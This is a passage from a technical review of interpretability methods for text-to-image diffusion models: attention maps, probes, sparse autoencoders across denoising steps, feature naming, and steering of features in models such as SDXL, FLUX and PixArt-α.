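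The maps also helped describe some of the model's mistakes. Tang and colleagues generated images from 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra". The model drew both objects 52% of the time when they were closely related and 61% of the time when they weren't. The two words' maps overlapped about twice as much for related objects. More than 70% of images were correct when the overlap was low, compared with at most 36% when it was high. This doesn't establish that overlapping attention caused the errors, because an image that merges two animals into one would also produce overlapping maps.

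An attention map shows where a word's information goes, but not what that information is or what later layers do with it. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden" while keeping all the attention maps from the first image. The shed still turned grey or wooden along with the shovel. Since the maps were identical, the difference must have come from the value vectors, which carry the content that attention moves.

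Newer work has refined DAAM without removing this limitation. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) scores how strongly each attention head responds to a concept, whereas DAAM treats all heads alike. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses DAAM as its baseline and says attention maps are useful for inspection but are not true object outlines.

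### Concept maps in diffusion transformers

In a diffusion transformer with joint attention, the text vectors change from layer to layer, and a map for a word that isn't in the prompt would require adding the word, which could change the image. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) solved this for FLUX by adding separate tokens for concepts such as "dragon" or "sky". These concept tokens pass through the layers using the same weights as the prompt tokens. They can attend to the image and to each other, but the image and the prompt can't attend to them, so the image stays the same.

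At each layer, the method computes the dot product of the attention output at each image position with the attention output for each concept token. It then converts the results at each position into shares that sum to 1 across the concepts, and averages these shares over several layers to produce the final map.

Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on photographs with known outlines, mixing the photographs with noise before passing them through FLUX. The scores below use the overlap measure from DAAM's test, in per cent. DINO and CLIP are image-recognition networks, included for comparison.

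| Method | Network | One main object (ImageNet-Segmentation) | Several kinds of objects (PascalVOC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | not tested |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary attention map | FLUX | 59.9 | 27.0 |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.5 | 38.1 |
| Attention map | DINO | 69.4 | not applicable |
| ConceptAttention | FLUX | 71.0 | 51.4 |

In the single-object test, the researchers told each text-based method which object to look for, so the score measures how well the method locates an object, not whether it recognises one. The gain over FLUX's ordinary attention map came from comparing attention outputs instead of queries and keys. The concept tokens also needed information from the image, and the score fell from 71.0 to 34.9 when Helbling and colleagues stopped them from attending to it.

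These results show that FLUX's activations separate objects well enough for its own text weights to locate them. But by design, the concept tokens can't affect the image. In this respect, ConceptAttention is more like a training-free probe than like DAAM, which records attention the model used to generate the image.

### Which blocks need to know the concept

Attention can also help locate a concept within the network. Studies of U-Nets, including one by Basu and colleagues (2024), had found that a few layers account for much of the knowledge of concepts such as a particular artist's style. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) investigated where such knowledge is located in the transformers PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA.

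Their measure includes the value vectors that an attention map omits. For each block, it calculates the vector that a word adds to an image position through attention:

contribution = length of the sum over heads of (attention weight × value vector × output matrix)

Zarei and colleagues averaged this over image positions, prompts and seeds, and ranked the blocks. They then tested the ranking by generating an image from a prompt such as "the Batman walking through a desert" while giving the highest-ranked blocks "a character walking through a desert" instead. If Batman disappeared, his presence in the image had depended on at least some of those blocks receiving his name.

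In PixArt-α, withholding the artist's name from four blocks removed the recognisable style for about 80% of artists. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's took about twelve. SANA's knowledge was concentrated in fewer blocks than PixArt-α's. In FLUX, removing famous people, places and copyrighted characters required changes to fewer blocks than removing animals.

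This is stronger evidence than a map alone, because the intervention changed the image. It shows that the other blocks couldn't reproduce the style from the name alone. It doesn't show that the chosen blocks store everything the model learned about Van Gogh's style, because they may only pass the name into the image stream, where later blocks turn it into brushstrokes. The ranking is still useful in practice. When Zarei and colleagues retrained only the selected blocks to add or remove a concept, unrelated images changed less than when they retrained every block.

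### Probes for depth and foreground

A model could also represent properties that no word in the prompt describes. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for two such properties in Stable Diffusion 1.4, each pixel's distance from the viewer and whether the pixel belonged to the main object or the background. The model had learned from images without any depth information.

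Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images, each in 15 denoising steps, and kept 617 after removing unsuitable ones. Generated scenes have no true depth, so they used two existing vision models to produce the labels. They trained a separate linear probe for each self-attention layer at each step, using 246 images for training and 371 for testing. Each probe applied the same weights at every position, and they enlarged its coarse predictions to the size of the image.

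In the table, the foreground score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match. The depth score is an average error, so lower is better. As controls, Chen and colleagues probed an untrained copy of the network and the separate network that converts between latents and pixels.

| Activations | Foreground (Dice) | Depth (error) |
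|---|---|---|
| Denoising network, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoising network, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Untrained denoising network, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Latent-to-pixel network, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Latent-to-pixel network, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The probes were almost as accurate at step 5 as at the end, and could roughly outline the main object by step 2, when the decoded picture still looked like noise. For one picture of a hotel room, the vision model that supplied the depth labels couldn't recover the layout from the decoded picture until step 11. The controls' low scores make it unlikely that the probes were computing depth themselves from the noisy latent.

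The network might still compute depth without using it. To test this, Chen and colleagues moved the outline of the main object 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations until the probe predicted the moved outline, then let the model finish with the same prompt and starting noise. The object in the new image matched the moved outline with a median Dice score of 0.69. The original image scored 0.46 against the moved outline, because large objects still overlap their old position after the shift. A similar experiment with shifted depth maps reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

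This is good evidence that the activations the probes read help determine the layout, but weaker evidence that the model uses the exact direction each probe found. The activations were adjusted with the Adam optimiser, which rescales the change to each number separately, so the edit could also move activations in other directions.

Changing the activations in late steps no longer moved the object effectively, even though the probes predicted its position slightly more accurately there than at step 5. The partly denoised image already fixes the layout by then, so a probe can accurately predict a property from activations that no longer have much influence on it. Researchers have since used probes to look for motion in video models, where predicting a property is likewise different from controlling it.

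## Sparse features in Stable Diffusion, and when they act

Unlike a probe for depth, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require a researcher to choose the property in advance. Surkov and colleagues were among the first to train SAEs inside a modern text-to-image model, using one that generates an image in a single step. Most models take many steps, so it matters whether a feature found at one step also exists at the others and has the same effect there.

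### Training on one-step images

SDXL Turbo's developers trained it to do in one to four steps what Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) does in many. Surkov and colleagues collected its activations from one-step generations, which use a single pass through the network. The SAE therefore has to handle only one noise level, and no later step can alter the effect of an edit.

The model's U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that receive the prompt through cross-attention. Each block adds an update to the residual stream at every image position:

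Δ = h_out − h_in

Here h_in and h_out are the activations before and after the block. The SAEs reconstruct Δ instead of h_out, which also contains what all the earlier blocks added, so the features they find come from that particular block.

To choose the blocks, Surkov and colleagues removed each block's update in turn and compared the resulting images for five prompts. Four blocks near the middle of the network mattered most: down.2.1, where the U-Net shrinks the image grid; mid.0, at the bottleneck; and up.0.0 and up.0.1, where it expands the grid again. Each block got its own SAE with 5,120 features, trained on 384 million updates of 1,280 numbers each, obtained from 1.5 million captions. These SAEs keep only the k strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising the sum of the feature strengths. With k = 10, they explained between 59% and 74% of the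 variance in the updates, depending on the block.

### What each block contributes

Removing down.2.1 changed the whole composition, including the size, orientation and framing of objects. Removing up.0.1 took away most of the colour and texture. Removing up.0.0 kept the composition but lost some local details. The effect of removing mid.0 was hard to describe. SDXL users already knew down.2.1 as the "composition" block and up.0.1 as the "style" block.

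The features fit this pattern. In an image of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, weakening one down.2.1 feature removed the strings of lights in the background, and weakening another removed the umbrellas. Features in up.0.1 corresponded to shadows, warm or cold light and the texture of animal hair. up.0.0 had features for suit buttons, collars and an animal's lower jaw. Several features in mid.0 responded to positions rather than objects, such as the lower right part of a face or the border of the picture.

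Surkov and colleagues checked these impressions with measurements on about 1,280 features per block. The table shows three of them.

| Block | Similarity of a feature's top images | Colour spread where the feature is active | Change inside / outside the active area |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 86.2 | 101.4 / 78.7 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 84.7 | 33.2 / 15.2 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 86.3 | 63.6 / 23.3 |
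| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 73.8 | 68.6 / 21.9 |
| Random images | 0.57 | 90.7 | not applicable |

The first measure is the average CLIP similarity between images that strongly activate the same feature. Images from a single prompt score 0.89, and images that activate the same neuron score 0.65 to 0.67. So the features are more specific than neurons, though not by much in mid.0. The second measure is how far the colours in a feature's active area differ from their average, on a scale up to 765. The lower value for up.0.1 suggests that its features are more closely related to colour.

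For the last measure, Surkov and colleagues strengthened a feature wherever it was already active:

Δ′ = Δ + β·s·d

Here s is the feature's strength at that position, d is its decoder direction, and β was 5. Features in up.0.0 and up.0.1 mostly changed the area where they were active, while those in down.2.1 changed the rest of the image almost as much as the active area. (The published table labels the changes inside and outside the active area the other way round, but the paper's text describes stronger effects inside it.) An activation map therefore doesn't reliably show which parts of the image a composition feature will change.

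### Naming features and testing the names

GPT-4o named the features of down.2.1. For each feature, the prompt contained images in which the feature was inactive, a series in which it became steadily more active, the images that activated it most, and copies of the active images with the inactive areas hidden. Typical names were "Yarn and Knitting Textiles" and "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". The same procedure gave unsatisfactory names in the other three blocks, where the effects are subtler, so the tests below cover only down.2.1.

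One test compared each name with the images that activated the feature. The average CLIP similarity was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random images and 0.25 for images generated directly from the name. A more demanding test used an empty prompt and replaced the block's whole update with a single feature:

h_out = h_in + γ·k·μ·d

Here μ is the feature's average strength when it is active. Multiplying by k makes up for the other features that would normally be active, and γ adjusts the overall strength. The generated images matched the names with a similarity of 0.19, almost as well as the images that activate the features. GPT-4o had not seen the generated images when it chose the names, so the match is good evidence that many features produce what their names describe.

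The same intervention in up.0.1 produced images that looked like textures. Their similarity to the word "texture" was slightly higher than that of real texture photographs (0.20 against 0.18). In up.0.0, the intervention produced abstract shapes with no clear relation to the images that activate the feature. Features in up.0.0 may need suitable context from other blocks before they have a recognisable effect.

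The names were less reliable for predicting when a feature would be active. Surkov and colleagues generated images from the 100 captions closest in meaning to each name. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of these images, but it covered more than 30% of the picture in only 27%. With random captions, it was active somewhere in 6% of images. Some names were probably too broad or wrong, and SDXL Turbo doesn't always draw what a caption asks for. The result also fits the absorption problem in language models, where a general feature stays inactive on examples that a more specific feature covers.

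### Moving features between images

A feature can have a convincing name and a visible effect without being better than a simpler way of editing. To compare them, Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark called RIEBench, with 296 pairs of prompts in nine categories of edit. The prompts in a pair differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with "pig". The model generates both images from the same starting noise, and a segmentation network outlines the pig in one and the bunny in the other. Each feature then gets a score:

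score = s_pig / (sum of all s_pig) − s_bunny / (sum of all s_bunny)

Here s_pig and s_bunny are the feature's average strengths inside the two outlines. The experimenter generates the bunny image again, adding the features with the highest scores and subtracting those with the lowest. A good edit makes the image match the "pig" prompt more closely, according to CLIP, without changing much else. The benchmark measures unwanted change with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look by comparing their activations in an image-recognition network.

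The SAEs, now with k = 160, were compared with two alternatives. One moved individual neurons, and each block has 51,200 of them. The other used no dictionary and transferred the block's whole update from the pig to the bunny. For the same amount of visual change, images edited with SAE features matched the new prompt more closely in every category except deleting an object, where the deleted object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

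Transferring the whole update was also highly effective, though. As more features were transferred, the SAE's results approached those of this simpler method, as expected, since the features add up to an approximation of the update. The main advantage of features is therefore for small edits that transfer only part of the difference. The comparison also provides little evidence about the feature names, because the benchmark chooses features by comparing two finished generations, without using the names.

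The highest-ranked features came mostly from up.0.1 for changes of colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for changes of object, content and pose. Features from down.2.1 rarely ranked highly, even though they had large effects when Surkov and colleagues edited images by hand. This may be because the paired images, which have the same starting noise and nearly the same prompt, already share most of their composition.

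### From one step to many

The SAEs were trained only on one-step generations, yet they still explained a large share of the variance in four-step generations from SDXL Turbo and twenty-step generations from the original SDXL. The set of active features settled quickly and then changed little from one step to the next. Edits worked in the original SDXL too, including adding a tiger texture to a pirate's face. Starting an edit later preserved more of the original image. Features in up.0.1 began to have an effect at later steps than those in down.2.1.

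Unlike Turbo, SDXL uses classifier-free guidance, which initially interfered with steering. When Surkov and colleagues added the tiger feature to both the prompted run and the empty-prompt run, the two effects cancelled and the texture didn't appear, even at twice the strength. Adding the feature only to the prompted run worked, but the best results came from also subtracting it from the empty-prompt run.

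They also trained an SAE on FLUX.1 schnell, the fast version of FLUX.1, using the updates of layer 18 in the image stream. They chose this layer because it had larger activations than other layers and changing it had a strong effect in earlier trials. The SAE had 12,288 features and was also trained on one-step images. Its features changed images in the four-step version and in FLUX.1 dev with 25 steps, though the evidence is a set of example images. The edit added the feature to every layer from 18 onwards, so it tests whether the direction is useful for steering, not what layer 18 does by itself.

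### Editing at the start, middle and end

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 50 steps and trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last steps. They did this for three blocks: the bottleneck and the block on either side of it.

Tinaz and colleagues named the features using object detectors instead of a language model. The detectors outlined and labelled the objects in 40,000 generated images. A feature received an object's label if its active area and the object's outline scored above 0.5 on the overlap measure from DAAM's test. They then used these labels to predict where each noun in a new prompt would appear, marking the positions where the active features had labels close in meaning to the noun.

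At the bottleneck during the first step, the predicted areas matched the final objects with a score of about 0.26. Information about where objects will appear is therefore present before the network has finished its first pass, while the predicted clean image still shows nothing recognisable. The prediction is rough. Marking the whole picture scored 0.20 in the earlier test of attention maps, although on different images, and the bottleneck has only 8 by 8 positions. By the middle step the score had nearly stopped rising, and the remaining changes were in detail. For example, the area for "church" at the last step no longer included the doors and windows, which by then probably had their own features.

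Tinaz and colleagues also edited the features to see whether they control the image. In one experiment, they tried to confine an object to one quarter of the image by strengthening its features there and removing them elsewhere. In another, they added a single feature at every position, for a cartoon look, a beach scene or a painting. The table gives the results for ten objects in the first experiment and 1,000 prompts in the second. The similarity columns give the CLIP similarity between the image and the feature's labels.

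| When the edit acts | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edits that raised similarity | Average rise | Visual change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (t from 1 to 0.6) | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle (t from 0.6 to 0.2) | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final (t from 0.2 to 0) | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

An object would be in the chosen quarter of the image 25% of the time by chance, so only the early edits clearly worked. Middle edits sometimes changed what was already in that quarter. For example, when Tinaz and colleagues tried to move a large book into the quarter with a teacup, the book stayed where it was and the teacup became a second book. Style edits worked best in the middle of generation. Early style edits rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style, and late ones changed only fine texture.

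The stages weren't compared on entirely equal terms. The strength setting for moving objects was 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. Early edits needed a high value, probably because the U-Net's skip connections carry information past the bottleneck. A stronger middle edit might have moved more objects, although a strength of 400 already distorted the images. The final stage also covers half as much of the process as each of the others. For style, any rise in similarity counted as a success, so the average rise is more informative than the success rates.

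Features from separate SAEs also have no built-in correspondence. Tinaz and colleagues chose the style features at the middle step, then looked for the features with the most similar labels at the other two, so an early "cartoon" edit could have failed because the feature chosen for that step was a poor match. A poor match is less likely to explain the results for objects, since those edits used every feature whose labels included the object's name.

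### The same order in other models

Other models settle the layout early too. *CAST* (2026) measured how well the predicted clean image matched the prompt at each step. The match rose steeply, then levelled off after about 11% of the process in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2 dev. By that point the predicted image already showed the main layout. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the activations of Stable Diffusion 2 and two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3, where the outlines of large objects settled within the first 20 to 30%. The percentages aren't comparable across models, because their schedules remove different amounts of noise at each step. But Stable Diffusion 3, Qwen-Image and FLUX are diffusion transformers, so early layout is evidently not limited to U-Nets.

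A one-step model has to produce layout and texture in the same pass. Surkov and colleagues' preliminary hypothesis is that it does so in order across its blocks, with composition in down.2.1, then detail in up.0.0, then colour and texture in up.0.1.

In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) found both orders together in the original SDXL. They trained a single dictionary on the same four blocks and all 50 steps. For most concepts, down.2.1 contributed the most feature activity throughout, but its share generally fell over the steps, while the shares of mid.0 and up.0.1 grew. When Lei and Yao suppressed the features for a horse or a motorcycle, the replacement object often kept the original's shape and position. So removing an object's identity doesn't necessarily undo the layout set by the early steps.

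### Telling the dictionary which step it is

With a separate SAE for each step, a researcher can't follow one feature through the process. Using one SAE for all steps avoids this, but that SAE has to cope with activations that change with the noise level. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, dealt with this by giving the encoder the current step t:

x_mod = x·(1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc·x_mod + b_enc))

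x̂ = W_dec·z

The first line rescales and shifts each number of the activation x by amounts that depend on the step. The scale and shift start from values the image model uses to adapt its layers to the noise level. TopK keeps only the strongest entries, as in Surkov and colleagues' SAEs. The decoder doesn't depend on t, so a feature has the same direction at every step, and only the conditions that activate it can change.

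Huang and colleagues trained such a dictionary for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, using 80,000 captioned photographs with added noise. Including the step improved reconstruction modestly on new images, lowering the average squared error from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raising the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction from 0.935 to 0.944. A simpler change, training on a random sixteenth of the positions in each image, raised the cosine similarity more, to 0.962 without the step and 0.964 with it.

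The high similarity also depends on a large number of features. The dictionaries had 73,728 entries, and the 5% sparsity setting would allow about 3,700 of them to be active at once, far more than researchers usually allow in language models. Having thousands of active features makes good reconstruction much easier, but it also makes it less clear that each feature is a separate part of the model's computation.

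Huang and colleagues found features for near and far, for whole categories such as eagles, and for parts such as beaks. They also saw the features change abruptly at the step where contours appear, which again suggests that coarse structure comes before detail. However, their training objective penalises differences between neighbouring steps, so some of the continuity in TIDE's features may come from this penalty instead of from PixArt-α. They give examples of image edits, such as removing Rococo ornament from a house and making a boy look older, but don't score them systematically, and they acknowledge that specialised editing methods still give better results.

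### Recording what changes between steps

An activation is usually similar to the one a few steps earlier. A dictionary that reconstructs every step therefore spends many of its features on content that was already there. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, first remove whatever a linear prediction from the previous activation can explain. Their method, ReSAE, takes the activation at one image position at six points in the process, a₀ to a₅, ten steps apart. For each later point it computes a residual:

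rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢ·aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

The matrix Wᵢ and the vector bᵢ come from an ordinary regression on training images. A single SAE then encodes the whole sequence (a₀, r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄, r₅).

Suppose an activation is a single number and the prediction is always 0.9 times the previous value. The sequence 10, 9, 13.1, 11.8, 10.6, 9.6 then has the residuals 10, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, apart from rounding. New content of size 5 entered at the third point and then faded along with everything else. A dictionary trained on the original sequence has to account for that content in each of the last four numbers, whereas it appears only once in the residuals that ReSAE uses.

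Each feature has a decoder direction with six parts, u₀ to u₅, one for each point. Running the prediction forwards turns them into directions in the original activation space:

φ₀ = u₀

φᵢ = Wᵢ·φᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ

A feature can therefore appear at one point and persist, and its direction can change gradually while it remains the same dictionary entry. This change in direction is the main difference from TIDE, where a feature's direction is fixed.

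Yeung and colleagues trained ReSAE on the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 50,000 images. It explained 31% of the variance in the residuals, compared with 18% for the same kind of SAE trained on the original sequences. It explained less of the variance in the original activations (47% against 58%), as expected, because ReSAE is trained to describe change. Its features also had clearer timing. For 64% of them, at least three fifths of the change fell between two neighbouring points, compared with 4% for the ordinary SAE. Part of this difference comes from measuring change relative to the linear prediction. With plain differences between activations, the figures were 59% and 37%.

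They then tested whether the features show when something enters an image. They took 290 prompt pairs from RIEBench, started generating with one prompt, and switched to the other at one of four known steps. A simple classifier predicted the switch step from the change in the features, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table also includes a steering test, in which each method pushed an image towards the other prompt. The steering score, shown with its 95% interval, is the gain in CLIP similarity at the same amount of visual change.

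| Method | Correct time, all features | Correct time, best five features | Steering gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 45% | 40% | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.49) |
| One SAE on the original sequences | 31% | 33% | 0.33 (0.18 to 0.49) |
| Separate SAE on the residuals at each point | 63% | 42% | 0.37 (0.20 to 0.54) |
| One SAE shared by all points | 35% | 32% | 0.20 (0.03 to 0.37) |
| SAE from the first point, reused at the others | not tested | not tested | 0.25 (0.08 to 0.41) |
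| Activations without an SAE | 53% | 39% | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.49) |

Separate SAEs located the switch best, but this result is trivial because each of their features belongs to one point, so the features that changed identify the time. ReSAE did best among the designs that can follow a feature across the process. Yeung and colleagues also identified the time without a classifier, using only the five features that changed most and the points at which they normally enter. This method was right in 60% of cases with ReSAE, compared with 25% for the SAE on the original sequences.

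Yeung and colleagues repeated the comparison on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images from category labels, testing ReSAE against a dictionary built like TIDE's. There were three possible switch times. With the best five features from each dictionary, ReSAE identified the correct time in 62% of cases and the TIDE-style dictionary in 54%. But earlier switches change an image more, and the overall size of the change in the features was enough on its own to identify the time in about 85% of cases for ReSAE and 90% for the TIDE-style dictionary. After the researchers removed this size information, the two were equally accurate with five features, but ReSAE remained clearly more accurate with all features.

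### Whether it is the same feature at every step

The results for SDXL Turbo suggest that step-aware dictionaries may be unnecessary, since features learned from one-step images can reconstruct and edit images made in twenty steps. Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Surkov and colleagues compared the active features at each step with those at the step before, and neighbouring activations are similar anyway. In Yeung and colleagues' data, reusing the activation from ten steps earlier explained 57% of the variance, and their fitted prediction explained 67%.

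Over longer spans, the features for a concept change. Lei and Yao listed the five most characteristic features of each concept at every step and compared each list with the one from the first step. In down.2.1, the average overlap fell from 0.75 early on to 0.49 at the end, and the other blocks showed the same trend. They used the same dictionary at every step, so the drop can't come from a mismatch between separate dictionaries. Giving the dictionary the current step as an input made little difference to which features they found for a concept. When they shifted the range of steps used for the search, the resulting lists had an overlap of 0.735 with that input and 0.720 without it.

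Most of the change seems to happen early. Yeung and colleagues found that activations over a 50-step generation fall into two periods: the first 10 to 15 steps, and the remaining steps, during which the activations differ mainly in scale. A dictionary that fits one step of the second period should therefore fit most of the other steps in that period. This would explain why Surkov and colleagues saw features settle quickly and then stay similar. The first period also ends at about the time the layout settles in several of the models above.

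A direction that exists at every step still has different effects at different steps. A feature for a cartoon look can change the style only before the style is settled, so its effect depends as much on the state of the image as on the feature. The choice of steps may therefore matter more for steering than the design of the dictionary. The last column of Yeung and colleagues' table is consistent with this. The SAE from the first point scored lower than ReSAE when reused at the other points, but the intervals overlap widely, and steering without any SAE did about as well as ReSAE. A step-aware dictionary is more useful for finding out when something enters the image, which was the purpose of ReSAE.

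This conclusion rests mostly on image activations in U-Nets. It may not hold for the text stream of FLUX.1, where Mazur and colleagues' transcoders had to be given the denoising step. The MLPs that these transcoders imitate depend on the step only through their input, whose distribution shifts during denoising. A dictionary trained at a single step may therefore transfer less well to other steps in this stream than it did in SDXL.

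## Choosing a feature and testing whether it controls the image

Even a good dictionary has tens of thousands of features, and someone who wants to generate a red dress has to find the right one. For their benchmark, Surkov and colleagues chose features by comparing the original image with one generated from the edited prompt, but a user who already has the second image has little need for the feature. The alternatives are to name every feature in advance or to search the dictionary with a text query. Both methods find features that respond to a concept, but a separate experiment is needed to test whether adding those features produces the concept in the image.

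### Naming features in FLUX.1

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin and colleagues trained SAEs on the image activations of the 12-billion-parameter model FLUX.1 schnell. They used 256 by 256 pixel images generated in one step and focused on layer 18 of the blocks that process text and image with separate weights, about halfway through the model.

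More than 99% of the features in their first dictionaries were dead, meaning they never activated, yet the dictionaries still explained over 60% of the variance in FLUX.1's activations. Most of that variance lies along a few dozen directions, so a dictionary can reconstruct the activations fairly well with fewer than 1,000 working features.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain how features die. Suppose one number in every activation is about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature whose encoder weight for the large number is +0.01 gets a contribution of 10 from it on every input, so it is always active. With a weight of −0.01 the contribution is −10, and ReLU sets the feature to zero every time. A feature that never activates gets no training signal, so it stays dead. The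 severity depends on the length of the average activation relative to the typical variation around it:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

Here μ is the average activation and σ lists the standard deviation of each number in the activation. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision and biology models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.89 with the share of features that were dead at the start of training. Subtracting the average activation removes this cause of dead features, but a second remains when a few directions hold most of the variance, because most features then never rank among the k strongest.

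Shabalin and colleagues addressed both causes by rotating the activations so that the main directions of variation became separate coordinates, then subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought the share of dead features below 30%. Skipping the rotation worked about as well, probably because the large variances in FLUX.1 already belong to individual numbers in the activation.

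Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, named each feature with a description and then scored that description. As the explainer, it received the images that activate a feature most, with the active areas painted blue. It described the highlighted part of each image, then what they had in common. As the judge, it received one highlighted image at a time along with the description and gave a score from 0 to 1. Its instructions were to be very critical and to give vague descriptions low scores.

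SAE features generally scored higher than individual neurons in the model's MLPs, although a few neurons that responded to connected areas with a fixed meaning scored extremely well. The scores don't measure how specific a feature's name is, because the test used only images that strongly activate the feature. A name could score well and still fit many images in which the feature is inactive. The same model was also both explainer and judge, and Shabalin and colleagues warn that the procedure may favour simple properties such as colour.

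### A dictionary of real activations

The comparison also included *inference-time decomposition of activations* (ITDA), which builds a dictionary with less compute. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) introduced it for language models in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*. Each dictionary entry is an activation the model produced, rescaled to length 1. To decompose a new activation, the method picks the entry that correlates most strongly with it, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has used a set number of entries. If the final error is above a threshold, the method adds the new activation to the dictionary.

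Building such a dictionary takes about 1% of the time an SAE needs because there is no encoder to train. The prompt and position each entry came from also serve as a rough label for it. In tests on language models, reconstructions were about as good as an SAE's for the Pythia models but substantially worse for Gemma 2.

On FLUX.1, ITDA reconstructed activations better than SAEs of similar size, and its automatic naming scores were comparable. But when Shabalin and colleagues inspected the features, they found that ITDA's mostly stood for colours, textures and regions of the picture, while the SAE's more often stood for objects such as hats and faces. The scores did not show this difference, which would matter to a user who wants to add a hat.

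### Steering FLUX.1 with a named feature

To steer, Shabalin and colleagues added a feature's decoder direction to the activations in a rectangular part of the image. This often produced what the feature's top images showed, but only if the prompt was related to the feature. For example, a feature for anime style changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". They suggest that a feature at this depth has little influence unless earlier layers have built something related.

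Steering was limited to the first five of seven denoising steps because steering at all seven caused visible artefacts. Subtracting a feature was less effective than adding one. It removed only small details and needed much more complex prompts to work at all. The evidence is all selected examples, with no count of how often steering succeeded.

The anime feature is a clear example of a feature whose meaning differs from its effect when steering. Features are named using the encoder, which Jørgensen and Hansen describe as the part that detects, while steering uses the decoder, the part that generates. Arad and colleagues found the same difference in language models.

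*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap for the image generator UnCLIP, which encodes an input image with CLIP and generates a new image from the encoding. The SAE had 65,536 features and was trained on the CLIP encoder, so the experiment did not directly test features inside the denoising network.

The researchers scored each feature for interpretability and steerability. For interpretability, they used an automatic method to find the concept in a fixed list that best matched the feature's activations. For steerability, they switched the feature on strongly and measured how much the generated image resembled the 16 images that activate the feature most. They counted above-average scores as high.

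| | High steerability | Low steerability |
|---|---|---|
| High interpretability | 11.9% | 14.5% |
| Low interpretability | 42.8% | 30.8% |

Of the interpretable features, 45% steered well, compared with 58% of the others, so a clear meaning did not help predict a strong effect here. Many features may have steered well without a clear meaning partly because the concept list didn't include what they represent. Because the cutoffs are averages, the percentages only show how features compare with each other, not how many are good enough to use.

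### Searching with a text query

*D-Scope*, by Xu and colleagues, represents each feature with pictures instead of a name. They generated 10,000 images and, for each feature, took one small patch from each image, around the position where the feature was most active. They then kept the 64 patches with the strongest activation. The search excluded features active in fewer than 64 images.

SigLIP 2, an image-and-text model like CLIP, turns each patch into a vector. The feature's representation is the weighted average of these vectors:

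vᵢ = norm(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · E(Pᵢⱼ))

E(Pᵢⱼ) is the vector for patch j of feature i, rescaled to length 1, aᵢⱼ is the feature's strength at that patch, and norm rescales the sum to length 1. Since text queries have vectors in the same space, finding a feature means finding the vᵢ with the largest dot product with the query vector r. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of making r from the text vectors t:

direct: r = t("red dress")

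contrastive: r = norm(t("red dress") − t("dress"))

Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first for dresses and the second for redness, with t("red dress") = (0.8, 0.6) and t("dress") = (1, 0). A dress feature, which responds to dresses of any colour, has v = (0.98, 0.2), and a red feature, which responds to red things, has v = (0.2, 0.98). With the direct query, the dress feature scores 0.90 and the red feature 0.75, so the method selects the dress feature, which doesn't help if the image already contains a dress. With the contrastive query, (−0.32, 0.95), the dress feature scores −0.12 and the red feature 0.87, so the method selects the red feature. If the original prompt specifies a competing property, such as a closed rose bud when the user wants an open rose, the method subtracts "rose bud" instead of "rose".

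For the edit itself, a segmentation network outlines the object in the unedited image. The program then generates the image again from the same prompt and seed, adding the chosen decoder direction at every denoising step:

h′ = h + M·ρ·R(t)·d

M is 1 inside the outline and 0 elsewhere, d is the decoder direction rescaled to length 1, and R(t) is the typical length of an activation at that step. With ρ = 0.3, the added vector is 30% as long as a typical activation.

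### Accurate dictionaries with few usable features

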